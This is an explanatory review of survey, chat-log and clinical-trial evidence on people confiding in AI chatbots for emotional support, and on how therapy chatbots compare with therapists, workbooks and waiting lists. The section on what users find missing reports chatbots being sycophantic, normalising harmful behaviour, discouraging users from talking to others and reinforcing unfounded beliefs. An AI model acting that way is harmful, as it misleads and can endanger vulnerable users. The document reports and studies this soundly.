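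Silberling (2026), in *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*, reported that 12% of American teenagers told Pew they used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 16% for casual conversation. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, asked people aged 12 to 21 more specifically whether they had sought advice from a chatbot when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. About 19% had, and 63% of those had told nobody. The team's earlier survey, in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, found 13% in February and March 2025. The wording changed slightly between the surveys, so growth in use may account for only part of the rise.

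| Survey | Who answered, and when | What the question covered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | Ever using chatbots "for emotional support or advice" | 10% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | The same adults | Ever using chatbots "for companionship" | 4% |
| KFF | 1,343 US adults, February–March 2026 | Mental health information or advice from AI in the past year | 16% |
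| Ueda and colleagues | 1,805 US adults aged 18–49, commercial panel, October 2025 | Using AI for mental health concerns at least one day in a typical week | 35% |
| OPEN MINDS | 507 US adults, December 2025 | Using chatbots to help manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs | 54% |
| Silberling, on Pew's survey | US teenagers, published February 2026 | Using chatbots for emotional support or advice | 12% |
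| McBain and colleagues | 1,009 Americans aged 12–21, November 2025 | Ever asking a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19% |

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals* cites a survey in which 52% of teenagers regularly used AI for companionship, a much higher figure than Pew's 12%. The two figures can't be measuring the same behaviour. A teenager who jokes with a chatbot playing a pirate might call it companionship in one survey and entertainment in another.

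If 10% is about right for adults, it is close to the 9% of older men in the Nagasaki survey who had discussed private problems with the owner or manager of a bar. The countries, ages and questions all differ, but confiding in a chatbot may already be about as common as confiding in a bartender.

### Why chat logs show so little of it

Chatbot companies can count conversations instead of asking people to remember them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, worked with the Harvard economist David Deming to analyse 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. Only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection, according to ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for*. Anthropic, which makes Claude, sampled nearly 4.5 million conversations for a 2025 study and classed 2.9% as affective, meaning that people wanted emotional support,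 advice or company.

It would be easy to conclude that the surveys exaggerate. But a share of messages is a very different thing from a share of people. UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, from the United Nations University, gives ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025 as about 2.5 billion messages a day from 700 million weekly users. The number of personal messages a day was therefore about

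2.5 billion × 0.019 = 47.5 million,

or 330 million a week. If everyone who confided in ChatGPT sent ten such messages a week, there were 33 million of them, just under 5% of users. If they sent two each, there were 166 million, or 24% of users. The share of messages is 1.9% either way.

The period a survey covers also matters. On these figures, the average user sends 25 messages a week, or 1,300 a year. Suppose every user had one bad evening a year and sent 25 messages about it. Those would make up 1.9% of all messages (25 ÷ 1,300), but every user could truthfully answer yes in a survey about the past year.

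The same average can also hide a few people who confide for hours. Ueda and colleagues classed 5.5% of their respondents as heavy users, who typically turned to AI about their mental health every day or for long stretches on several days a week. Emotional use of ChatGPT may likewise not be noticeable in platform-wide averages, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*.

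Counting users instead of messages gives a better sense of scale. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 700 million users, that is about a million people a week.

The results also depend on how the laboratories define their categories. In OpenAI's study, about 11% of messages involved personal reflection, exploration and play (Euronews, 2025), almost six times the share on relationships or personal reflection. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which continues the analysis, defines "expressing" as sharing views or feelings without wanting information or action. Someone who asks for help wording a letter to an estranged brother wants action, so the message might be counted as writing. Counts can also be too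 high, since Anthropic found that its counselling category included therapists using Claude to draft clinical paperwork.

A newer study, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), covered about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026. In 6% of them, people asked what they should do in their own lives. This figure isn't comparable with the earlier 2.9% for emotional use, because the new category included questions about careers and money. Relationships were the topic of 12% of the guidance conversations, or 0.7% of the total. Claude classified the conversations, and Anthropic's staff checked only a small subset by hand.

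Neither company's logs include the apps that people choose specifically for companionship. Replika alone reported more than 40 million users in 2025. Outsiders also can't easily check the laboratories' results. Anthropic concedes in *Enabling independent research* that published analyses often answer the laboratories' own questions, and describes a pilot in which three outside institutions ran their own studies of Claude data.

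### A therapist, a friend or nobody

To find out whether AI was replacing professional care, Ueda and colleagues asked the 511 respondents who had used AI for their mental health and had ever seen a professional whether they had seen professionals more, less or about as often since they started using AI. Of these respondents, 28% said less often.

Chatbots may not have caused all of this apparently large loss for counsellors, because therapy also ends for ordinary reasons. In the full sample, 48% had seen a professional only in the past and 22% were still seeing one. Someone who finished a course of therapy in spring and took up ChatGPT in summer could truthfully answer "less". To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed to compare these people with former clients who never used AI.

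In *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*, West Health-Gallup pollsters asked a narrower question, whether information from AI had led people to skip a provider they otherwise would have seen. Among recent users of AI for health, 14% said yes, which Gallup projects to be about 14 million adults. But the question covers all health care, so skipping a visit for a sore throat counts the same as skipping one for a panic attack. The net effect on visits also depends on how many people made an appointment because of AI.

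KFF found that 42% of people who had used AI for mental health later followed up with a mental health professional. Some of the other 58% had only looked up a symptom, and others had no realistic way of seeing a professional, so not all of them were clients lost to AI. Uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured adults to use AI for mental health advice (30% against 14%), and many of them probably would not have seen a professional otherwise.

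Some people use both chatbots and professional care. In McBain and colleagues' survey, 28% of young people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health had used a chatbot for advice, compared with roughly 17% of the rest. Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed 202 Americans who had recent mental health problems and used AI for support, and 71% were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both. People in more distress are likely to try many kinds of help, so neither result shows that using a chatbot leads people to seek professional care. Almost everyone in the second sample also had a diagnosis, which usually means they had already seen a professional.

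In *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), Vecchione, Ye and colleagues followed 18 Americans who used general assistants for emotional support, some of them for six months. Most used the chatbot to fill gaps, when a therapist wasn't available or a worry seemed too small to take to a friend. Several had stopped therapy because of the cost, and one of them used a chatbot to "dissect and pick my own brain" instead. A survey might record that person as a client lost to AI, even though cost was at least part of the reason they stopped therapy.

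Friends and relatives are still the usual confidants. When Ueda and colleagues let people choose up to three sources of help, 60% chose family and 58% chose friends. Among Pew's chatbot users, 72% thought chatbots made no difference to their relationships, 13% thought they helped and 15% thought they hurt. But people may not notice a friendship fading, so detecting it requires measuring the same people repeatedly, as in the study of Character.AI users described later.

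Chat logs are even less help with this question. In Anthropic's study of personal guidance, 22% of people mentioned that they had sought support elsewhere, including from friends and professionals. The rest may also have had other support but not mentioned it. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell from transcripts whom people would have asked instead of a chatbot.

Whether chatbots replace counsellors depends heavily on whether users act when a chatbot recommends one. In Varadarajan and colleagues' sample, 89% said AI had suggested professional or crisis support, and nearly all of them approved. Yet people who received this suggestion more often were no more likely to report contacting a professional. The odds ratio was 1.09, where 1 means no association, with a range of uncertainty from 0.66 to 1.86. Suggestions to contact a friend or relative were associated with twice the odds of contacting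 someone they trusted. This wasn't an experiment, and a chatbot may be more likely to suggest friends to users who have mentioned some. The next section covers trials that measured willingness to seek therapy, which are a better test.

### The reasons people give

In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, more people turned to AI to avoid burdening others than because of cost. Asked why they had turned to AI rather than a person, 62% said they didn't want to burden or worry anyone, about 31% said they couldn't afford professional help, and 29% said they couldn't get it soon enough. Asked for their most important reason, 49% chose one involving other people, such as being a burden or being judged, and 19% chose a barrier to care.

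Many of these people did have someone to talk to, since only 40% said there was no one they trusted. They were protecting their friends or their friendships. One participant in Vecchione and colleagues' study worried that friends get tired of a person who always complains, and didn't want to spend their time together venting. A respondent in the larger survey expected other people to want something useful in return for emotional support. People don't have to give a chatbot anything in return, so it suits those who feel they have already asked too much of their friends.

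That sample probably understates how much cost matters, because most of the people in it were already in care. In KFF's national sample, 19% of those who used AI for any kind of health question said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason for doing so, including 32% of those with household incomes below $40,000. Among users under 30, 38% had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over.

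Low prices also attract people who could afford a human provider. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found that 34% of adults used chatbots for health, and 22% of adults did so partly because they were cheap or free. That is about two thirds of users, compared with the fifth in KFF's poll who gave being unable to afford a provider as a major reason. The questions aren't identical, but the gap suggests that the extra amount many people would pay for a human is less than the price of an appointment.

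People may also confide in chatbots because they are available at all hours. A desire for quick information or support was the most common major reason for using them in KFF's poll, at 65%. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that conversations in the company's logs shifted from business correspondence towards emotional support and medical questions outside the working week. People have more free time at weekends, so this doesn't necessarily mean that they had looked for a counsellor and found none available.

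Shame comes up in nearly all the interview research. One of Vecchione and colleagues' participants felt judged when talking to a real person, even one who wasn't judging, but not when talking to a chatbot. In *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in Britain with mental health conditions, who valued the lack of judgement and being able to disclose things at their own pace. In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026) found the same attractions in Reddit discussions, along with anonymity, though they don't claim that Reddit posters are typical of AI users. About half of the people in Kikuchi and colleagues' survey who used chatbots for health wanted information on something they were uncomfortable talking about.

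About a fifth of Varadarajan and colleagues' respondents were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One was looking after a husband with Alzheimer's disease and had nobody to watch him if a hospital admitted her. Free therapy on a Sunday evening wouldn't solve her problem, because a professional could still act on what she told them.

These explanations may make the decision to confide in a chatbot sound more deliberate than it was. Most of Vecchione and colleagues' participants had started with work, school or practical tasks and drifted into personal matters. One couldn't remember how it began, and noticed only when a conversation upset them. If many users start this way, the reasons they later give researchers may better explain why they continued than why they started.

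### What users find missing

In KFF's poll, 85% of those who had used AI for mental health were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers, though only 27% were very satisfied. The interview studies recruited current users, so they include few people who quit after a bad first experience.

Americans as a whole are more doubtful. In a survey by Kikuchi and colleagues, 39% said chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, while 19% said they do more to help. Adults under 30, who use chatbots for emotional support more than older adults do, were even more negative, at 49% to 23%. They may have friends who overuse chatbots, or they may think chatbots are fine for themselves but bad for others.

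Complaints about chatbots have surprisingly little to do with coldness. When Varadarajan and colleagues asked people to rate the importance of seven qualities, honesty about uncertainty and limits came first and emotional warmth last, although all seven were rated highly. Most respondents (81%) had received generic or repetitive replies. One person felt worse whenever ChatGPT forgot what they had told it.

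In the survey, 74% of respondents had encountered sycophancy, the habit of agreeing too readily, and it was more strongly linked to bad outcomes than any other behaviour. Anthropic found it in 9% of Claude's guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Claude was more likely to be sycophantic when users pushed back. It also gets only one partner's account of a quarrel, whereas a friend who knows both can say that the other has a point. Anthropic reports that newer models halved the rate for relationships, on a test built from conversations that earlier models had handled badly.

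Users also lack reliable confidentiality. ITPro reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has warned people against using ChatGPT as a therapist because the law doesn't protect what they tell it.

Chatbots fall short most seriously in emergencies. Purohit and Heuer's interviewees, most of whom had been in therapy, found chatbots useful for everyday worries and loneliness but inadequate for crises, trauma and complicated social situations. Among Varadarajan and colleagues' respondents who considered help with staying safe from suicidal or self-harm urges very important, 61% said AI provided it often or almost every time. More than half of the whole sample had seen a chatbot normalise harmful behaviour, discourage them from talking to others or reinforce an unfounded belief. Of the 21 people who had been in psychiatric hospital during the past year, 19 reported at least one of these.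 They were recalling conversations from some of the worst periods of their lives, so the exact proportion is uncertain.

Varadarajan and colleagues asked respondents to rank six replies to someone who discloses suicidal thoughts. Acknowledging the person and then showing crisis resources ranked highest. Respondents were divided on the obvious remedy, connecting the person to a human immediately, which 22% ranked first and 25% ranked last. Support for showing resources or handing over to a human was strongest among people with no recent suicidal thoughts and almost vanished among those with the most signs of risk. Some of them, like the woman caring for her husband, may have gone to a chatbot because it couldn't call anyone.

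## Clinical trials of therapy chatbots

Most people who have used AI for their mental health are satisfied with the answers, but they may be no less depressed than before. Testing whether a chatbot reduces depression requires a randomised trial. The results so far depend a good deal on what the chatbot is compared with, and one that does better than a waiting list may do no better than a workbook.

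Most of the trials use the same two questionnaires. The PHQ-9 asks how often a person has had each of nine symptoms of depression in the past two weeks, and gives a score from 0 to 27. The GAD-7 does the same for seven symptoms of anxiety, with a maximum of 21. A score of 10 or more on either is a common cut-off for a problem that may need treatment. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that a patient would notice a change of about 3.3 points in depression or 3.7 in anxiety.

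### Scripted chatbots

Scripted chatbots, such as the original Woebot, pick from prewritten replies. Generative chatbots write their own, so they can respond to details nobody planned for, but they can also produce replies nobody has checked.

In *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression*, Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017) randomly assigned 70 people aged 18 to 28 to two weeks of Woebot or to a self-help e-book. Depression fell more in the Woebot group, with an effect size of d = 0.44 according to the review *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*. The researchers came from Stanford and Woebot's maker, and developers have been involved in most of the trials since.

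*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten trials with 1,301 participants. Eight of the ten chatbots were scripted. On average, the chatbots reduced depression relative to the control conditions (d = 0.40). They had no detectable effect on anxiety (d = 0.03, uncertainty range from 0.15 in the chatbots' favour to 0.09 against).

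The anxiety result may reflect how rarely the chatbots used exposure, in which the client faces a feared situation in gradual steps. Therapists often use exposure to treat anxiety, but only one of the ten trials included it. Yuan and colleagues suggest that chatbots have difficulty running exposure because they can't see when someone is becoming too frightened to continue.

The 0.40 for depression is probably too high. Small trials in the analysis tended to find larger effects than big ones, which can happen when small trials with disappointing results go unpublished. The largest trial, with 487 adults in Malawi, found almost no effect (d = 0.07). When Yuan and colleagues split the trials by type of chatbot, they got 0.25 for scripted systems and 0.27 for generative ones. Both are well below the overall 0.40, apparently because this part of the analysis gave large trials more weight. They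 also estimated that the true effect in a new, similar trial would probably fall between 1.09 in the chatbot's favour and 0.30 against it.

The chatbots did better against books (0.53) than against waiting lists (0.19), which is odd because a book should help more than no treatment. This may be another effect of small trials, since the five trials that used books had only 312 participants in total, while the three that used waiting lists had 814.

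The analysis included only two generative chatbots, so the similarity between 0.25 and 0.27 doesn't show that the newer technology makes no difference. Therabot and Kai, the two generative systems with the most prominent trials, are not among the ten. Woebot's maker has tried generated replies, and Campellone and colleagues (2025) reported that, with guardrails, these replies preserved the user experience and the relationship with the chatbot.

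### Therabot against a waiting list

Researchers at Dartmouth College built Therabot and tested it in what Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes as the first clinical trial of a generative therapy chatbot. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues report the trial in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. They used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 American adults who had major depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them Therabot, with daily prompts to use it, and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

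After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by an average of 6.13 points with Therabot and 2.63 points on the waiting list. After eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.93 and 4.22 points. The difference of 3.5 to 3.7 points is just large enough for a patient to notice. But by eight weeks the waiting list group had improved more than half as much as the Therabot users, so much of the users' improvement would probably have happened without it.

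The standard deviations of these changes were close to 6 points, which gives

d = (6.13 − 2.63)/6.08 = 0.58

at four weeks and 0.62 at eight. Heinz and colleagues reported 0.85 to 0.90. They used a cumulative-link mixed model, which treats questionnaire scores as ordered steps instead of quantities and separates out lasting differences between one person and another. That leaves less variation to divide by, which would explain the larger figures. Both calculations are legitimate, but it would be a mistake to set Therabot's 0.9 beside the 0.40 for older chatbots and conclude that generative AI had doubled the effect. With a d of 0.58, the average user improved more than about 72% of the people waiting. With 0.85, it would be about 80%.

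The anxiety results show the same discrepancy. After four weeks, scores had fallen by 2.32 points with Therabot and 0.13 points without it. That difference also works out to an effect size of about 0.58, but the reported values were around 0.8.

Participants used Therabot for more than six hours on average, which Dartmouth compares to about eight therapy sessions. They rated their alliance with it about as highly as patients typically rate theirs with a human therapist. No one in this trial saw a therapist, though, so the comparison is with patients in other studies, who had different problems and expectations. *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, covered in the next section, reports a Swedish trial with both human and AI arms.

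A waiting list is an especially lenient comparison when people have answered an advertisement for a new kind of therapy, because half of them then learn that they have to wait for it. Researchers can't hide from participants whether they are talking to a chatbot, and participants fill in the questionnaires themselves. Some of the 3.5 points may therefore reflect disappointment in the waiting group and hope in the chatbot group.

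### Kai and group therapy

*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, by Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, reports the trial that comes closest to a direct comparison of AI and therapists. It ran in Israel between April and October 2025 and assigned 995 distressed university students to 12 weeks of a chatbot called Kai, 12 weeks of face-to-face group therapy, or a waiting list. Kai runs in WhatsApp or iMessage. It combines open conversation with structured exercises, sends morning and evening check-ins, and draws on what the user has mentioned before.

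Anxiety fell by 2.17 points more with Kai than with group therapy, which is the basis for the claim that AI beat therapists. But Kai's advantage over the waiting list was almost the same, at 2.15 points, so group therapy did no better than waiting on this measure.

A second paper on the trial, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health outcomes* (2026), gives the average scores. It covers 977 students and reports nearly the same differences between the groups as the first.

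| Group | Anxiety at start | Anxiety at 12 weeks | Depression at start | Depression at 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 | 7.64 | 6.72 |
| Group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 | 8.15 | 7.88 |
| Waiting list | 7.50 | 8.66 | 7.91 | 8.90 |

Anxiety among Kai's users fell by less than a point, and more than half of the difference of about two points between the groups came from the other students' anxiety rising. That could still be a benefit. The lead author, Anat Shoshani, has said the trial took place during a prolonged period of national stress, and if stress was raising everyone's anxiety, Kai may have protected its users from some of it. The difference amounts to a respectable effect size (d) of roughly 0.44, but it is smaller than the 3.7 points that a patient would notice.

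To show that Kai beats therapy, the trial would have needed a therapy that worked. If Kai beats a therapy that does no better than a waiting list, that means something went wrong with the therapy or the trial, and it isn't a reason to give up on therapy. On depression, group therapy did beat the waiting list, by 1.25 points, but Kai's lead over group therapy was only 0.65 points, too small to pass the threshold that Shoshani and colleagues had set to allow for testing several outcomes.

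Group therapy failed even though licensed psychologists led the sessions and covered more than 90% of the planned material, and students attended an average of 10.3 of the 12 sessions. Each 90-minute session had about 20 students, so an equal share of the time would have been four and a half minutes each. These students spent an average of about 77 minutes a week in therapy, close to the estimated 82 minutes Kai's users spent with it, but all of the time with Kai was about the user's own problems. A counsellor who sees one client at a time offers that too, so the trial may have compared individual attention with a class.

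Shoshani's explanation is that anxiety flares up late at night or before an exam, when no group is meeting. This is plausible, but Kai offered both individual attention and help at any hour, so the trial can't separate their effects. The explanation also fits poorly with Yuan and colleagues' result, since most of the scripted chatbots in their analysis were also available at all hours and did not reduce anxiety.

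About 91% of the students in group therapy found the sessions helpful and 88% had learned new ways of coping, even though their average anxiety score went up. This is a good reason not to treat chatbot users' satisfaction as evidence that chatbots work. But more of Kai's users wanted to continue afterwards (76%, against 58% of the students in group therapy), and some group members complained about the commute and the fixed weekly time.

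Among students who began the trial with an anxiety score of 10 or more, 56.5% of those with Kai had dropped below 10 by the end, compared with 10.4% in group therapy and 7.3% on the waiting list. These percentages look far more dramatic than a gap of two points, partly because a student who goes from 10 to 9 counts as having left the clinical range. It is also surprising that only 8 of the 110 students on the waiting list dropped below 10, since more would normally have done so on their own.

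Kai helped lonely students more, with an anxiety benefit of 2.92 points for those with high loneliness and 1.14 points for those with low loneliness. The loneliest students also wrote about twice as many words to it each week. Shoshani and colleagues found that students who sent more messages improved more, and argue that this explains why lonely students did well. But students chose how much to write, and those who were starting to feel better may have kept writing for that reason.

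HCPLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD* reports that the students rated Kai about as warm and competent as the human group leaders. Shoshani calls this a "digital therapeutic alliance". According to the trial's registration, the questionnaire asked about professional competence and empathy, which is narrower than Bordin's idea of an alliance as a bond plus agreement on goals and tasks. A psychologist with 20 people in the room also has less chance than most therapists to seem warm to each of them.

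Shoshani is a professor at Reichman University and chief psychologist at Kai.ai, the company that makes Kai. To reduce the risk of bias, a research assistant with no link to the company carried out the randomisation, and the data analysts didn't know which group was which. Shoshani's own description of the result is also more cautious than some of the coverage. She told HCPLive that she wouldn't describe it as AI being "better than therapy".

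While students used Kai, software scanned the messages for signs of acute distress, and licensed clinicians reviewed what it flagged and could contact the student. The trial excluded anyone who was acutely suicidal, psychotic, in therapy or taking psychiatric medication. The average student had mild symptoms, so these results may not carry over to the people who most need counsellors. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress improved slightly in all three groups, with no difference between them.

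Three months later, Kai's users still scored 1.58 points lower for anxiety than the students who had been in group therapy. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* notes that about 35% of each group had stopped answering by then.

### Individual therapy and other human help

Individual counselling would be a fairer comparison for Kai than group therapy, and Shoshani's team planned to test it. Their ISRCTN registration, *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025), describes a second experiment with three groups: Kai, weekly individual sessions at the university's counselling service for three months, and a waiting list. The planned completion date was August 2025. The registration lists no results for this experiment, and both of the papers described above are about group therapy. If the counselling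 service did well, the claim that Kai beats therapists would have to be dropped. If counselling, like group therapy, did no better than a waiting list, that would suggest something unusual about these students or that year.

*Digital Conversational Agents* describes a trial in which four weeks of Woebot was non-inferior to a standard CBT group led by a clinician, judging by average depression scores and the number of participants whose scores remained high. The review found no effect size or significance test reported for this result. Without a margin and a range of uncertainty, "non-inferior" means little more than that the two averages were close.

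*AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* (2026) compared online therapy from an AI, online therapy from peer counsellors, and no treatment. Anxiety fell in both treated groups, but neither did significantly better than the untreated group in the main analysis, which included everyone assigned to a group. The peer counsellors' group did when the researchers counted only people who finished, but this is weak evidence because it depends on excluding just three people who dropped out. Anxiety fell by an average of 3.57 points with a peer counsellor, which is close to a change that a patient would notice.

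*Combining Artificial Intelligence and Human Support in Mental Health* (Palmer, Marshall and colleagues, 2025) reports a British test of a digital anxiety programme from the company ieso. The programme delivers therapy through conversational software, and human staff support the users. The researchers compared 299 users with the records of similar National Health Service patients, rather than randomising people. They concluded that the programme was better than waiting and non-inferior to therapy delivered by a person.

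This is encouraging, because the comparison was with ordinary treatment that does work. But matching can only balance what the records contain. Someone who volunteers for a digital programme may be more motivated, or more comfortable on their own, than a patient of the same age with the same score who asked for a therapist. Because the programme includes human support, a service that used one like it would still need staff, though it would need fewer hours from therapists for each patient.

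### A workbook, or ordinary ChatGPT

For many people, the realistic alternative to a therapy chatbot is some other kind of self-help. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) compared Limbic Care, a generative AI app, with a digital workbook. The company behind the app ran the six-week trial, which recruited 540 American adults who had symptoms of anxiety or depression and were not in therapy. Both groups could choose a course on low mood, worry or sleep, and the exercises were the same. The workbook presented them as text with boxes to fill in. The app went through them in conversation, and users could also just talk to it about how they felt.

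People opened the app 2.4 times as often as the workbook and spent 3.8 times as long with it, but anxiety and depression improved no more with the app than with the workbook. McFadyen and colleagues had predicted that the app would reduce symptoms more as well as be used more, so this result counts against their hypothesis and their own product. People who chose the app's guided sessions had a larger fall in anxiety, but they selected themselves, and the keenest workbook users might also have done better than average.

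If a workbook, which can't listen, relieves as much distress as a chatbot that writes sympathetic replies, the sympathy may add little to the exercises, at least for people with moderate symptoms over six weeks. But the trial had no untreated group, so both groups may have improved with time, with little help from the app or the workbook. People spent far longer with the app, and may have got something from it that symptom scores don't measure, as bar regulars presumably do from talking to a bartender.

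Kuta and colleagues compared their specialised therapy chatbot, ChatMind, with ChatGPT, a general assistant. ChatMind follows solution-focused therapy, in which the client describes a problem and what they hope for, then settles on a small step towards that hope. One group was to complete nine ChatMind sessions in three weeks. A second was to have nine conversations with ChatGPT, treating it as a therapist and talking about whatever was bothering them. A third group did neither.

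Depression scores on the PHQ-9 fell more with the chatbots than with no treatment, by 2.67 points for ChatMind (an effect size of 0.47) and 2.47 points for ChatGPT (0.44). Both differences are smaller than the 3.3 points that a patient would notice. Neither chatbot had a significant effect on anxiety, well-being or scores on a second depression questionnaire, which measures how much the symptoms interfere with daily life.

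PHQ-9 scores differed by only 0.19 points between the two chatbots. The trial had 147 participants, and more than a third skipped the final survey, so the uncertainty range for that difference runs from 2.59 points in ChatMind's favour to 2.20 in ChatGPT's. Any advantage of the specialised ChatMind over ChatGPT was too small for a trial of this size to detect, but the trial doesn't show that the two are equally good.

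More people finished the nine conversations with ChatGPT (62%) than the nine sessions with ChatMind (39%). Some of this gap may come from how the researchers counted, because ChatGPT users only had to confirm each week that they had done their conversations, while the ChatMind app recorded sessions. ChatMind also required a promotional code, and its fixed format may have become repetitive.

This small trial is the most relevant one here to how people use AI, since many people who confide in a chatbot use a general assistant. It used GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced with much stronger models. Kuta and colleagues told participants when to talk and for how long, and excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment. They did not test the experience of someone who talks to ChatGPT for hours every night or who is severely ill.

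If larger trials find the same result, the makers of therapy chatbots will have trouble persuading people to pay for them for symptom relief. They might still argue that their chatbots are safer. ChatMind detected language about self-harm and redirected users to national helplines, while the ChatGPT group relied on OpenAI's own safeguards. The researchers reported no safety incidents, but many would be unlikely among 147 fairly healthy people over three weeks.

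### Whether users still want a therapist

Counsellors' caseloads also depend on whether chatbot users go on to seek professional help. In the survey described earlier, people whom AI had told more often to seek it were no more likely to report doing so.

The Kai trial used a standard questionnaire to measure whether students intended to seek therapy. When Shoshani's team submitted the trial's registration in May 2025, a few weeks after the trial began, they predicted that Kai's users would end up less inclined to seek traditional therapy than students in the other two groups. The prediction seems to have been right. Dolan (2026), in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*, reports that people who used Kai became less likely to say they intended to seek therapy. Dolan doesn't give the size of the change, and the trial's abstract doesn't mention it, so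 this is weaker evidence than the symptom scores.

One explanation, which the team also put in the registration, is that students who feel better may see less need for a therapist. Another possibility is that Kai made some of them comfortable enough to put off treatment they still needed. For instance, a student with traumatic memories might feel calmer after talking to Kai and drop the idea of therapy, although Kai did no more for post-traumatic stress than a waiting list did. Counsellors lose clients in both cases, but only in the second do students go without treatment they need.

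People who have already asked for a therapist may behave differently. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention* (2026) offered Wysa, another mental health chatbot, to patients waiting for talking therapy in London. Only 99 of the 625 patients invited (16%) agreed to take part, though the paperwork of a trial, rather than the chatbot, may have put some of the others off.

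The researchers eventually randomised 76 patients but lost contact with 30 of them. Depression scores changed by an average of 2.62 points among patients with Wysa and 2.59 among those without it. With so few patients left, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Patients liked being able to use the chatbot at any time, but its limited conversational ability put some of them off using it.

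Neither trial can show how many appointments counsellors lose to chatbots. The Kai team recorded whether students intended to seek therapy, not whether they booked it, and a student who says on a questionnaire in July that she doesn't need therapy may still book a session in November. The trial also excluded everyone who already had a counsellor, so it could not show whether chatbots draw people away from counsellors they are already seeing.

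## Comparing AI and human sessions, and the effect of knowing which is which

Symptom scores can't show how well a chatbot handled its conversations, so researchers have asked clinicians to mark the transcripts. The scores also can't show whether users cared that they were talking to a machine, so researchers have told some people the truth about who was writing and misled others.

### Marking whole sessions

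Raters usually score cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) sessions on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale. They give 0 to 6 points for each of 11 skills, for a maximum of 66, and a score of at least 40 conventionally counts as competent. Some of the skills, such as understanding the client, would be useful in any therapy. Others are specific to CBT, such as setting an agenda, finding the thoughts that cause the trouble and agreeing on homework.

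Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues (2026) used this scale to compare AI with licensed therapists in *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*, published in *Nature Medicine*. Their company, Limbic, makes the Limbic Layer, software that adds clinical reasoning to an ordinary language model. In the study, 227 people had a live, unscripted session with a plain model (GPT-4, Claude, Gemini or Llama 3), the same model plus the layer, or a licensed CBT therapist. Twenty-two clinicians then rated the transcripts without knowing who or what had conducted each session.

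Models with the layer scored higher than the human therapists on every skill, including empathy and the technical parts of CBT. Limbic reports that 74.3% of the AI sessions beat the top tenth of the human ones. The layer raised scores by an average of 43% over the plain models, whichever model it ran on. A 43% rise would take a session from 28 points, a clear fail, to 40.

The people in the sessions, however, gave the AI and the human therapists statistically indistinguishable ratings. Clinicians reading a transcript may reward an orderly agenda or a well-phrased summary that does little for the client, at least within one session. Clients may also be poor judges of a therapist's technique, as most people would be of a surgeon's.

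Emora Health, a children's mental health company, notes that only six human therapists took part and that all the sessions were in text. With so few therapists, the result depends heavily on who they were. Text also suits a language model, which can write a careful paragraph in seconds, better than it suits a therapist who normally talks to clients face to face and now has to type while they wait.

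Limbic also analysed 19,674 conversations from 8,920 real users of its app. Of the users with the most exposure to the layer, 52% recovered over about ten weeks, compared with 33% of those with less. But users weren't assigned their level of exposure, and people who are improving may be more willing to stay for structured sessions. Some users were also seeing a National Health Service therapist at the time. In the randomised trial described earlier, Limbic's app relieved symptoms no better than a workbook, so high ratings for technique don't guarantee a better recovery.

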